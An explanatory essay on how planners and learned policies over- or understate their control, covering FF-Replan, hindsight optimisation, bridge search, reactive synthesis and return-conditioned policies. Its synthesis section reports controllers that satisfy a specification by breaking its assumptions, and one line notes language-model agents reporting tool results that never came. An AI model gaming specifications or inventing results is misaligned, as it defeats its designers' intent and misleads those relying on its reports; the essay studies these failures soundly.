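The study was a demonstration, and Lempert and colleagues say its model was too simple to support real policy advice. For example, the model left out education and scientific research, so neither could serve as a lever.

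### Later decision makers

A rule that runs for decades needs later governments to carry it out. Today's government can't choose for them, so they are not levers, but unlike the weather, they have goals and respond to what they find. Lempert and colleagues list their information, values and abilities under X. In the model, later decision makers take over once they detect that the environment's capacity to support people has changed. They then choose whatever best serves their own goals, which may mean reducing pollution faster or protecting people from the damage. The uncertain inputs are what they want and how well they notice problems, and the model calculates what they do.

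Today's choices can still affect later leaders' decisions. In Safety Valve's worst case, pollution causes waves of epidemics in the South, and the South's later leaders do not respond because they give no weight to health. Safety Valve scores −10. A strategy with a looser target that governments must meet at any cost scores −2, because it prevents the environmental decline that would have put those leaders in charge.

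The model understates how much today's policymakers influence their successors. Lempert and colleagues argue that successful long-term policymakers shape their successors' values, but in the model those values do not depend on the near-term strategy. The model also overstates policymakers' control by keeping the near-term strategy in force until someone detects environmental damage. In the worst case for No Increase, governments stick to the target while the South's economy collapses, but real governments would probably abandon it.

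A later case comes from 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. If the guarantee lapsed and a large attack followed, a later Congress might compensate owners who had no insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that it would pay them nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied the compensation from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors, and found that the guarantee saved money over a wide range of assumptions. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion. The agencies had relied on a later Congress refusing to compensate uninsured owners, which the Congress of 2007 could not guarantee.

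### Whose levers? The Colorado River

The 2003 study was not designed for a particular decision maker, whereas many parties make decisions about the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states, and a long list of treaties, agreements and court rulings governs who gets the water. The *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), which the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal water agency, carried out with the seven states, applied robust decision making to the period up to 2060. It produced 23,508 futures by combining four scenarios for water supply, each with many possible sequences of river flow, with six scenarios for demand and two assumptions about how the main dams would operate after 2026.

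The study collected more than 150 suggestions for levers from the public and others, reduced them to about 30 representative options, and grouped many of these into four portfolios. A simulated manager tracked reservoir levels and recent river flows and added the next option in a portfolio when they fell too low. Without new measures, Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, dropped below a critical level in about 19 percent of the simulated years from 2041 to 2060. The most inclusive portfolio reduced this to 3 percent. Even using every option in that portfolio as soon as it became available did not prevent failure in some futures.

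The single simulated manager stood in for federal agencies, seven states, cities and farmers. All four portfolios included conserving a million acre-feet (about 1.23 billion cubic metres) of farm water a year, which none of these parties could deliver alone. The 3 percent figure is therefore an estimate of what the parties might achieve by acting together, not a prediction that they will.

The study also left out the levers that were hardest to agree on. It listed proposals for changing how the states share the water but did not assess them, because they raised significant legal and policy questions. It treated dam operations after 2026 as an assumption, and no portfolio included an option to change how the reservoirs operate. Reclamation chose no portfolio and stated that nothing in the study affected any state's legal rights.

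Those operations later became the main point of dispute. In June 2026, with the states deadlocked, Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan unless they agreed on one (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). The final environmental statement came out in July, after years of stalled negotiations (Cohen, 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*). The federal plan cuts supplies to the lower states, Arizona, California and Nevada, but leaves cuts in the upper states voluntary (Bolster, 2026, *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*). In August the Interior Department (2026) issued operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 and a ten-year framework for developing later ones.

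The federal government can thus treat the cuts to the lower states as a lever, but it should put the upper states' voluntary savings under X. Arizona would have to put both under X and list its own conservation, its bargaining position and any legal action as levers. One XLRM table can describe what the whole basin could do, but a party choosing its own actions needs a separate table.

### One planner for the world's climate

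Climate research has the same problem with nearly two hundred governments. Many studies start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how population, education, economies and technology might develop over this century. These accounts leave out new climate policies. Modellers add policy separately, by choosing a limit on warming and making assumptions about when each region starts to act. They can then test one policy against several backgrounds, or several policies against one background, which keeps policy levers (L) apart from uncertainties (X). A drawback of this separation is that the standard growth projections leave out the economic damage from climate change, so growth is the same whether or not climate policy succeeds. This understates what policy can change.

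Other models calculate which policy is best. The economist William Nordhaus's DICE model treats the world as a single economy and finds the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the greatest total welfare over time. It therefore represents the decisions of many governments as one choice.

A simple example shows what this leaves out. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and an emission cut costs the country making it 5 units and brings every country a benefit of 1. A world planner would have all ten make the cut, giving each a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5. But a government deciding for itself would lose a net 5 − 1 = 4 by making the cut, whatever the others do.

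Modellers can reasonably defend the world optimum as a benchmark, which shows what full cooperation could achieve and so how much the world loses without it. Nordhaus has also presented optimisation as a way to simulate competitive markets. That argument works better for saving than for emissions, since people who emit carbon dioxide do not bear most of the damage. Modellers can also drop the assumption of full cooperation. Nordhaus and Zili Yang did this in RICE, a version with separate regions, and found much smaller emission cuts when each region pursued its own interest than when all regions cooperated.

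It is a mistake to read the benchmark as a forecast or as advice to one government. The 2003 RAND study can be misread this way, as can AI policy proposals addressed to an unspecified "we". The study's Safety Valve strategy sets targets for both the North and the South in a single decision, and Lempert and colleagues state that their global perspective leaves out how one region's policy might affect another's choices. A government seeking advice for itself could list its own emission cuts and the treaty terms it offers as levers, put other governments' responses under X, and model how those responses depend on the offer.

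## What happens when a planner may choose the outcome of chance?

A planning program takes a starting point, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The search is much faster if every action has one certain result, so researchers often rewrite a problem that involves chance as one without it, which they call determinization. One common form turns each possible result of an action into a separate action, so the planner can choose the lucky result. This is a nearly pure case of overstating an agent's control. Even so, a planner of this kind beat most of its rivals on competition problems, largely because bad luck in those problems usually caused only delays. It does badly on problems where the agent can't recover from a single unlucky result.

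### How FF-Replan removes chance

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a program of that name that works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the problem so that every action has one certain result.
2. It passes the new problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a sequence of actions.
3. It carries out these actions one at a time until something happens that the plan did not predict.
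4. It makes a new plan from wherever it has ended up, and continues until it reaches the goal or can find no plan.

The program has two versions, which differ in the first step. The single-outcome version keeps only the most likely result of each action. The all-outcomes version keeps every result and turns each one into a separate action.

Suppose a robot arm that tries to pick up a block succeeds 75 percent of the time and otherwise drops the block on the table. In the all-outcomes version, the arm has two actions, "pick up the block" and "drop the block on the table", and both always work. If the plan contains either one, the real arm tries to pick up the block. The rewritten problem contains no probabilities, so the planner can choose a result that happens once in a hundred attempts as easily as one that happens 99 times. Getting a block onto the table normally takes two actions, but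 a failed pick-up does it in one, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that FF made use of such failures.

### A delivery with no spare tyre

One problem in a 2004 planning competition offered two routes, only one of which had spare tyres. In a version with hypothetical numbers, a van can take a short road of three legs with no spares, or a long road of five legs with a spare within reach on every leg. The van has a 0.2 probability of a flat tyre on each leg. A flat strands the van permanently on the short road, but takes only one extra action to fix on the long road.

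The all-outcomes version splits each leg into "drive without a flat" and "drive with a flat". The shortest plan is to drive the three short legs without a flat, and the planner treats this plan as certain to work. The true probability of arriving is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The long road always gets the van there, in an average of 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6 actions, but the planner rejects it because, without flats, it takes five actions and the short route takes three.

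Replanning after a surprise doesn't help, because the first surprise is the flat, and after that no plan can reach the goal. The single-outcome version keeps only the most likely result of each leg, which is no flat, so it makes the same choice as the all-outcomes version. Policies trained on recorded behaviour can be similarly optimistic.

### The competition record

The single-outcome version won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in which each planner had up to 30 attempts at each problem. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. It succeeded in every attempt at stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where an accident only adds work. Both versions failed most of their attempts at the problems in the first three rows of the table. These problems have dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

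| 2004 problem | Single-outcome successes (of 30) | All-outcomes successes (of 30) | Best other planner (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Two routes, one without spare tyres | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Air travel with unreliable actions | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the exploding-blocks problem, putting down a live block can destroy the table or another block. No other planner ever solved this problem, so accounting for probabilities did not guarantee success. On the two-route problem, though, one of them reached the goal every time.

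The air-travel problem has no such trap, but some of its actions have only a very small chance of working. The single-outcome version kept only the more likely result, which was failure, so it could not find a plan. The all-outcomes version assumed success, tried again whenever an action failed, and always arrived eventually.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the all-outcomes version unofficially on the nine types of problem from the 2006 competition. It came first in five and second in the other four. They attribute this result partly to the problems. The exploding-blocks problems of 2006 were much easier than those of 2004 because the explosions mattered less. Many of the tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and in those that did, the program's success seems to have been luck. The program was also fast, which helped it with large problems that more careful planners could not solve.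 According to Geisser and colleagues (2019), because determinization had succeeded, later competitions used problems in which chance matters more.

### Why it matters whether a step can be undone

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If the agent can repeat a failed step, each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the plan reaches the goal in an average of 12.5 actions. If any failure is final, the plan succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. FF-Replan predicts ten actions and certain success in both cases.

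*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) worked out when removing chance from a problem leads to worse decisions, and called such problems "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a blog post by treszkai, summarises the conditions. More than one path must lead to the goal, and the agent must have a real choice between them. One choice must also be more likely than another to lead to a dead end, although either might still reach the goal.

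The van's problem meets all these conditions. If the short road were the only one, the planner would still be wrong about its chances but would have no better option. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) note in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that such cases are common, for example when actions can fail or resources are limited. The planner may then aim to maximize the probability of reaching the goal.

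In Little and Thiebaux's simplest example, someone is stuck on a roof. Calling for help always works, while climbing down alone carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Both versions of FF-Replan would choose to climb, because that plan is shorter.

One possible repair is to penalize unlikely results. If each result's penalty is minus the logarithm of its probability, the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that relies on the single most likely sequence of events. The planner then has the climber call for help, which works with probability 1, rather than climb, which works with probability 0.6. But it still sends the van down the short road, where the only successful sequence has probability 0.512. On the long road, the most likely sequence is five legs without a flat, with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. All 32 possible sequences on the long road reach the goal, but this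 method counts only the most likely one.

*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) proposes a compromise. The planner uses the true probabilities until a set number of exceptional events have happened, and then assumes that there will be no more. Allowing for one flat gives the short road its true value of 0.512, because one flat strands the van. If the van carried one spare, the planner would have to allow for two flats. If it allowed for only one, it would calculate that the van was certain to arrive, when the true probability is 0.896.

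### Planning with hindsight

Hindsight optimisation stops the planner from choosing chance outcomes. It draws a complete future at random, which fixes in advance what every action would lead to. In one such future, the van would have a flat on the second leg of the short road and on the fourth leg of the long one. The planner finds the best plan for that future, repeats this for many other random futures, and combines the results.

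The choice depends on how the planner combines its plans for the different futures. Yoon and colleagues suggested choosing the first action that appears most often in these plans. For the van, that is still the short road, because it is clear, and therefore quicker, in 51.2 percent of futures. Another method averages, across the futures, how well the agent could do after each first action. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) uses this method to guide drivers looking for a parking space. If the van's planner averages the chance of arriving, the short road scores 0.512 and the long road scores 1, so the planner correctly chooses the long road.

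Averaging still assumes that the planner will know the future once it has taken its first action. Suppose the long road now has only a 0.7 chance of getting the van through. The other way starts with a bridge and then splits into two tracks, each with an independent 0.512 chance of being clear. In each imagined future, the planner takes a clear track if there is one, so it fails only if both are bad. It therefore estimates the chance of arriving at 1 − 0.488² ≈ 0.762 and chooses the bridge. But a real driver can't tell which track is clear, and arrives with probability 0.512. With five tracks, the estimate would rise to 0.97, but the driver's chance would still be 0.512.

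To put this in symbols, let *a* now stand for a whole plan, including its responses to what the agent observes, and *e* for a whole future. Then:

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · V(a, e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ V(a, e) ≤ maxₑ maxₐ V(a, e)

The first expression is the true value of the best plan, the second is the hindsight estimate, and the third is the value if the planner can choose the outcome of chance. For the two tracks, the values are 0.512, 0.762 and 1. P(e) does not depend on *a* here because each future already specifies the result of every action, much as the patients' response types did in the medical example. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) derives a version of the first inequality.

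If the flats come from nails that a road crew has already seen, phoning the crew before the fork would raise the driver's chance from 0.512 to 0.762. But a hindsight planner assigns no value to the call, because it assumes it will know about the nails anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) acknowledges that the method never deliberately gathers information and so performs poorly when it needs to. This matters less for the paper's robots, which infer a person's goal from how the person operates the controls, because they keep receiving this information without seeking it.

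According to *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022), hindsight solutions are also useful for learning but can't serve directly as a policy, because the agent has to act before it has seen the whole sequence of chance events.

### Strategy fusion in card games

Card-playing programs have the same flaw, which researchers call strategy fusion. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, studied how programs search for good plays in bridge. One player, the declarer, sees and controls two hands but can't see the opponents' cards. A common type of program deals the hidden cards at random many times, works out the best play for each deal as if all the cards were visible, and picks the card with the best total score.

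*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a hand in which the declarer has all the high spades except the queen. The declarer can win all four spade tricks by guessing which opponent has the queen. A program that plans by imagining deals can see the queen in each one, so it always picks the right opponent and counts on four tricks. In a real game, it has only a 50 percent chance of winning all four. The program has combined two strategies, one for each position of the queen, although the declarer has to choose between them without knowing where the queen is.

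The best way to play this hand is to start with other suits, which may show how the spades are divided. But *GIB* (2011), a paper on a leading bridge program, points out that the sampling method never suggests such an "information gathering play". The method sometimes gathers information by accident, because it tends to put off important decisions.

A sound strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same mix of actions, in situations the player can't tell apart. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) states this rule formally and shows that breaking it can also make a program too cautious. In its example, a player can leave a game of rock-paper-scissors and score −0.6, or play and score 0 on average. The program works out the opponent's best reply to each throw separately, as if the opponent could see the throw. It therefore values playing at −1 and leaves.

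In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (1998), Frank and colleagues compared sampling with two new algorithms on a large set of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66 percent, while the better new algorithm solved over 95 percent and helped them find five errors in the expert text the problems came from. Textbook problems probably demand more careful play than ordinary hands, so the gap may be smaller in real games. Cazenave and Ventos still described sampling as the state of the art in computer bridge in 2019.

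### Controllable and uncontrollable events

Engineers who design controllers often separate choice from chance before they start planning. In the theory of supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, every event is either controllable or uncontrollable. A supervisor can block a controllable event, such as starting a machine, but not an uncontrollable one, such as the machine breaking down. The supervisor can enforce a rule only if no uncontrollable event would break the rule while the supervisor is following it. In the van example, the supervisor can't forbid flat tyres, but it can forbid the turn onto the short road, which keeps the van from being stranded.

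Reactive synthesis, a related method, automatically builds a controller from a logical specification by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) defines how to find the states from which the controller can ensure that the next move reaches a target. A state qualifies if it is the controller's turn and at least one move leads to the target, or if it is the environment's turn and every possible move does.

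Computer scientists call uncertainty angelic if one good result is enough, and demonic if every result must be good. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan treats chance as angelic. Standard synthesis treats the environment as demonic, which is safe but so strict that it would reject the short road even if the chance of a flat tire were one in a million.

If the short road were the only one, a synthesis tool would report that no controller can guarantee arrival. Designers can then add assumptions about the environment. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes how tools can do this automatically. The tool finds environment behavior that would make the controller fail, adds an assumption that rules it out, and repeats this until some controller can succeed. The added assumptions can again overstate the agent's control. For example, assuming that the short road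 causes no flats would make a controller possible, but this is no evidence that the assumption is true.

### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

A specification with assumptions has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the system will satisfy the guarantees". Logically, such a statement is also true whenever the assumptions are false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player.

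Majumdar and colleagues show a synthesis tool doing the equivalent with two robots in a small maze. The first robot must keep visiting two corners, and the designers assume that the second will keep visiting the other two. Both have to use the same middle passage. The designers want the first robot to wait for the second to pass before going through. But the tool produces a controller that waits for the second robot to move away, parks the first robot in one of the corners the second needs to visit, and keeps it there forever. The second robot can no longer do what the designers assumed, so the controller satisfies the specification even though the first robot has stopped visiting its own corners.

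The designers understated the first robot's control by writing down the second robot's visits as a fact about the environment, although the first robot can prevent them. The tool's model of the maze includes this control, and nothing in the specification rules out using it. This is a common problem. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) reports that conventional methods often produce systems that actively work towards violating their assumptions. It proposes ranking the levels of cooperation between system and environment, and gives a procedure that finds a system at the highest level possible.

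Majumdar and colleagues instead require that, at every point, the environment can still satisfy the assumptions about what it will keep doing. In the maze, this produces the controller the designers wanted. That controller still relies on the second robot to make its visits when nothing prevents it.

Designers can also test their assumptions in advance. Bloem and colleagues describe a check that swaps the roles of system and environment to determine whether the environment could satisfy the assumptions whatever the system did. If it could, no system the tool produces will prevent it from doing so. They consider this condition rather strong. The maze fails it because either robot can block the other.

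An assumption that passes the check can still turn out to be false. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, and the system may stop serving planes altogether. They argue that a good system should keep serving the planes as well as it can, for example by responding a little more slowly.

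## Why do policies trained on recorded behaviour misjudge what they control?

A policy can learn entirely from recordings of what earlier agents did and what happened next, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in driving. But the recorded outcomes depend on luck as well as the agents' choices, and the recordings often leave out what the agents knew. If someone asks the policy for a result that earlier agents reached by luck, it copies their actions and succeeds only when the luck recurs. If the policy imitates an expert who knew more than the recordings show, it may treat having made a guess as evidence that the guess is right. Language models also learn from recorded behaviour, and agents built on them sometimes report results that no tool returned.

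### Asking for a high reward

A return-conditioned policy learns from recorded behaviour to predict what an agent did, given the agent's situation and the total reward, or return, that it went on to collect. To use the policy, someone enters a high return, and the policy takes the action it predicts. Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that uses the same type of neural network as language models, made this method popular.

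Yang and colleagues give the example of a choice between a 1 percent chance of receiving 100 and a certain 10. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 uses of each action, and the risky one yielded 100 ten times and nothing otherwise. All ten episodes that ended with 100 began with the risky action. A policy asked for 100 therefore always takes that action and gets 1 on average, whereas a policy asked for 10 takes the safe action and gets 10.

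The policy's prediction about the recordings is correct, since any recorded agent that got 100 must have taken the risky action. With *R* for the return, and P(a) for how often the recorded agents took action *a*, the prediction is:

P(a | R) = P(a) · P(R | a) / Σₐ′ P(a′) · P(R | a′)

Only the risky action can yield 100, so the probability of that action given *R* = 100 is 1, whether the chance of getting 100 is one in a hundred or one in a million. More data or a larger network would not help, because the mistake is using this prediction to choose an action. The policy can repeat the risky action but can't control whether it yields 100. FF-Replan makes the same mistake when its plan relies on a one-in-a-hundred result.

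The method can also fail when success is common. Yang and colleagues tested it on a choice between two options. In one version, the better option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the recorded agents chose the better one only 10 percent of the time. Each option therefore produced half of the recorded successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A policy conditioned on success chooses each option half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always choosing the better option would earn 0.9.

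### Removing luck from the request

Yang and colleagues' repair, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the requested return with a learned label, *z*, which summarises what happens later in an episode. The label may contain information about the agent's actions but not about chance events. Once we know the history and the current action, the label must not change the probability of any next reward or next state:

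P(e | a, z) = P(e | a)

Another part of the system learns the average return for each label. To act, the system draws many labels, picks the one with the highest average return, and follows the policy for that label. In the example, a label can indicate that the agent took the risky action, but not that the 1 percent event then happened. The average return is 1 for the risky action's label and 10 for the safe action's label, so the system takes the safe action.

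Earlier methods limited how much a label could reveal about any part of the future. Yang and colleagues point out that a strict limit also removes information about actions, while a loose one still lets the label reveal chance events. They prove that under their constraint, the predicted average for a label equals what the policy will achieve. The proof assumes that chance events are as frequent in the recordings as in reality and that training introduces no errors.

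With 1,000 recorded choices between the two options, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average in every version tested, while the return-conditioned policy always split its choices evenly. Another test used a simulated frozen lake, where the agent may slip sideways. When 30 percent of the recorded actions were random, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer did about equally well. At 50 percent, Dichotomy of Control did better however slippery the ice was. At 70 percent, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. One limitation of the method is that it can't join the good parts of several mediocre episodes into one good plan.

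### Traffic that may not cooperate

Asking for a more modest return does not always solve the problem. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other yields 6 or 4. A policy asked for 10 takes the first action, which averages 0. The second action has the best possible average, 5, but no recorded episode ends with exactly 5, so the policy has no examples of the return the user should want.

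The proposed solution, SPLT, trains two models on the recordings: one of how the ego vehicle, which the policy controls, might behave, and one of how its surroundings might respond, such as whether an oncoming car will turn or go straight. Each model has at most 16 settings, so the program can simulate every combination, of which there are at most 256. It picks the behaviour whose worst predicted result is best, carries out the first action, and repeats the calculation. This is the worst-case rule again, maxₐ minₑ V(a, e), in which the program chooses the ego vehicle's behaviour but not how the traffic responds.

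In Villaflor and colleagues' simplest test, the ego vehicle follows another car. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last moment. Otherwise it accelerates to top speed, and the ego vehicle can't tell beforehand which it will do. The ego vehicle earns reward for the distance it covers in ten seconds and loses 100 if it crashes. The researchers also used a realistic driving simulator, first in a town with dense traffic and then on a wider range of city and motorway routes.

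| Method | Two cars: success | Two cars: average return | Town: success | Wider routes: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 100% | 58.0 | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Return-conditioned, asked for the highest recorded return | 50% | 28.5 | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Return-conditioned, request tuned by hand | 100% | 73.4 | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| SPLT | 100% | 78.5 | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| SPLT, but choosing by the best predicted result | 69% | 46.6 | not tested | not tested |
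| Implicit Q-learning | 100% | 68.9 | 99.0% | 66.5 |

In the two-car test, when Villaflor and colleagues set the return-conditioned policy's target to the highest return, it crashed every time the other car braked. When they set the target to the average return of the best recorded driver, the policy never crashed but scored only 68.9, because it held back even when the other car sped away. Another target did better, but they had to find it by trial and error. SPLT almost matched the best recorded driver, who scored 78.6.

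The most informative comparison is between the two versions of SPLT. Both model the vehicle's behaviour separately from the traffic's, but one picks the behaviour with the best worst case, and the other picks the behaviour with the best result in any predicted future. Switching from the first rule to the second, with no other change, reduced the success rate from 100 to 69 percent. Modelling the traffic separately therefore doesn't help much if the planner still acts as though it can choose what the traffic does.

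The evidence from the realistic simulator is weaker. In the town, SPLT had a higher success rate than the policy conditioned on the highest return, but that policy's results varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs. Implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions instead of imitating episodes with a given return, did better than SPLT. On the wider routes, the hand-tuned return-conditioned policy scored slightly higher than SPLT.

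### What became of return conditioning

Researchers have since refined the method and explained more precisely when it works. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) conditions the policy on the return over part of a trip instead of the whole trip, because other traffic has less effect on the shorter stretch. The policy also estimates uncertainty as it drives, so it can plan more cautiously.

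Two overviews from 2026 treat the dependence on luck as a known limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that asking for a high return favours actions with a chance of a very high payoff over those with the best average payoff. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method may also fail if the recordings contain no high-return behaviour, or only fragments of it in different episodes. It also suggests that training language models on people's preferences can be seen as a large-scale form of conditioning on good outcomes.

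*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the user's aim. For example, a user who wants the highest average return should not define success as a return of 100. When the two match, imitating successful episodes cautiously improves on the recorded behaviour.

In the choice between two options, the recorded agents earned 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on average. The return-conditioned policy earns 0.5, which is a large improvement but still well below the 0.9 from always choosing the better option. If we recorded the new policy and imitated only its successes, it would choose the better option 90 percent of the time, and after another round about 99 percent. Repeating this would not help the policy asked for 100, because every episode that reached 100 would still begin with the risky action.

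### Treating one's own action as evidence

A policy can also misjudge its control when nobody asks it for a particular result. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

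If the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is:

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The two ones and the zero come from the expert's habit of always opening box 1 if the prize is there and never opening it otherwise.

Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself by imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random, say box 1. If the model treats this choice like one of the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that it will find the prize. The calculation would give the same result if the model had picked box 2.

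The correct probability is still 0.5, because the model's random choice had nothing to do with where the prize was. The model should treat its choice as an intervention, which leaves the expert's habits out of the calculation:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 0.5

A policy can learn from what it finds in a box, but its own decision to open the box is not evidence about what is inside. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating that decision as evidence a self-delusion.

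The mistake can grow when the model acts repeatedly. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If a model treats its own plays as the expert's, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best machine, rather than any given rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so playing a machine and losing doubles them when it should reduce them.

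| | Before playing | After one loss | After two losses on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model treats its plays as the expert's | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Model treats its plays as interventions | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The table shows the model's probability that the machine it is playing is the best one. In one simulation by Ortega and colleagues, a model that made this mistake played the same inferior machine 19 times out of 20, although that machine paid out only five times. Two of the three runs with the mistake settled on an inferior machine. In all three runs without it, the model found the best machine and was mostly playing it by the end.

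The problem disappears if the recordings include everything the expert relied on. If a note on the boxes showed where the prize was and the model could read it, the expert's choice would add no information. The problem also stays small if the model's observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

Ortega and colleagues argue that asking a policy for a good outcome can cause the same kind of delusion. The user chooses the request, but the policy treats it as evidence about hidden facts. In the two-box puzzle, a request for the prize contains no information about where the prize is. A model that treats the request as a report of what happened will predict that whichever box it opens contains the prize.

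As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let the model act during training and then have the expert show what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's action, but the history it receives contains its own action, so it learns not to draw conclusions from its own past choices. The expert must be available during training, because if the model opens box 2 where a recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Ortega and colleagues considered how to do this with recordings alone an open problem.

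### Retraining on the model's own actions

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy that needs no expert during retraining. They let a model act, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on those recordings.

One experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were always the same, but those of the other five varied from game to game. The experts in the recordings knew the full code, so every switch they flipped ended up in the right position. A model trained on these recordings could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the rest, and it tended to predict that its guesses had opened the lock.

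Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predictions about whether the lock would open and the true probabilities. Retraining reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means a perfect match. The model became much better at predicting when it had failed, but its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, since retraining could not reveal the hidden part of the code.

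Retraining works only if the new recordings include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text goes back into its training data as though people had written it, training on that text will only confirm the model's errors. Douglas and colleagues avoided this by labelling the failed attempts as failures.

They also described predictor-policy incoherence, a form of understated control in which a model may choose its next action as if its later actions will be no better than those in the recordings. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart.

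Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always picks two more diamonds and wins. It chooses this better opening less often because earlier players usually wasted it. It wins two thirds of its games, but it could win them all by always starting with a diamond. If we retrain it on its own winning games, it starts with a diamond half the time and wins 75 percent. After two more rounds of retraining, it wins 90 percent.

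Douglas and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a limited number of steps and a single win-or-lose reward, repeating this process leads to the best policy. They tested it on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining, the average score of a model asked to win rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the proof only shows that incoherence disappears in the long run.

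These experiments used small models and simple games. Douglas and colleagues suggest that similar effects may explain part of the benefit of training language models on their own answers, but they leave tests on full-sized language models to later work.

### Keeping tool output out of the training signal

Several systems from 2025 train language models on their own attempts to use a search engine. The record of each attempt is a single text containing both what the model wrote and what the search engine returned. Training on the whole text would treat the search results as though the model had chosen them, a problem the padlock game avoids.

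*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separates the text a model writes from the text a search engine returns. When the model finishes writing a search query, the program stops it, runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue. If the final answer is correct, training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in that attempt. Tokens (words or parts of words) from the search engine get a weight of zero in this adjustment, a technique called masking, so only the model's own tokens count. The model can still read the search results and use them in its answer, but it does not learn to produce them.

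Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without masking and tested it on seven sets of questions. The model averaged 43.1 percent exactly correct answers with masking and 34.3 percent without, and it did better with masking on all seven sets. The test didn't measure whether masking also made the model less likely to invent search results.

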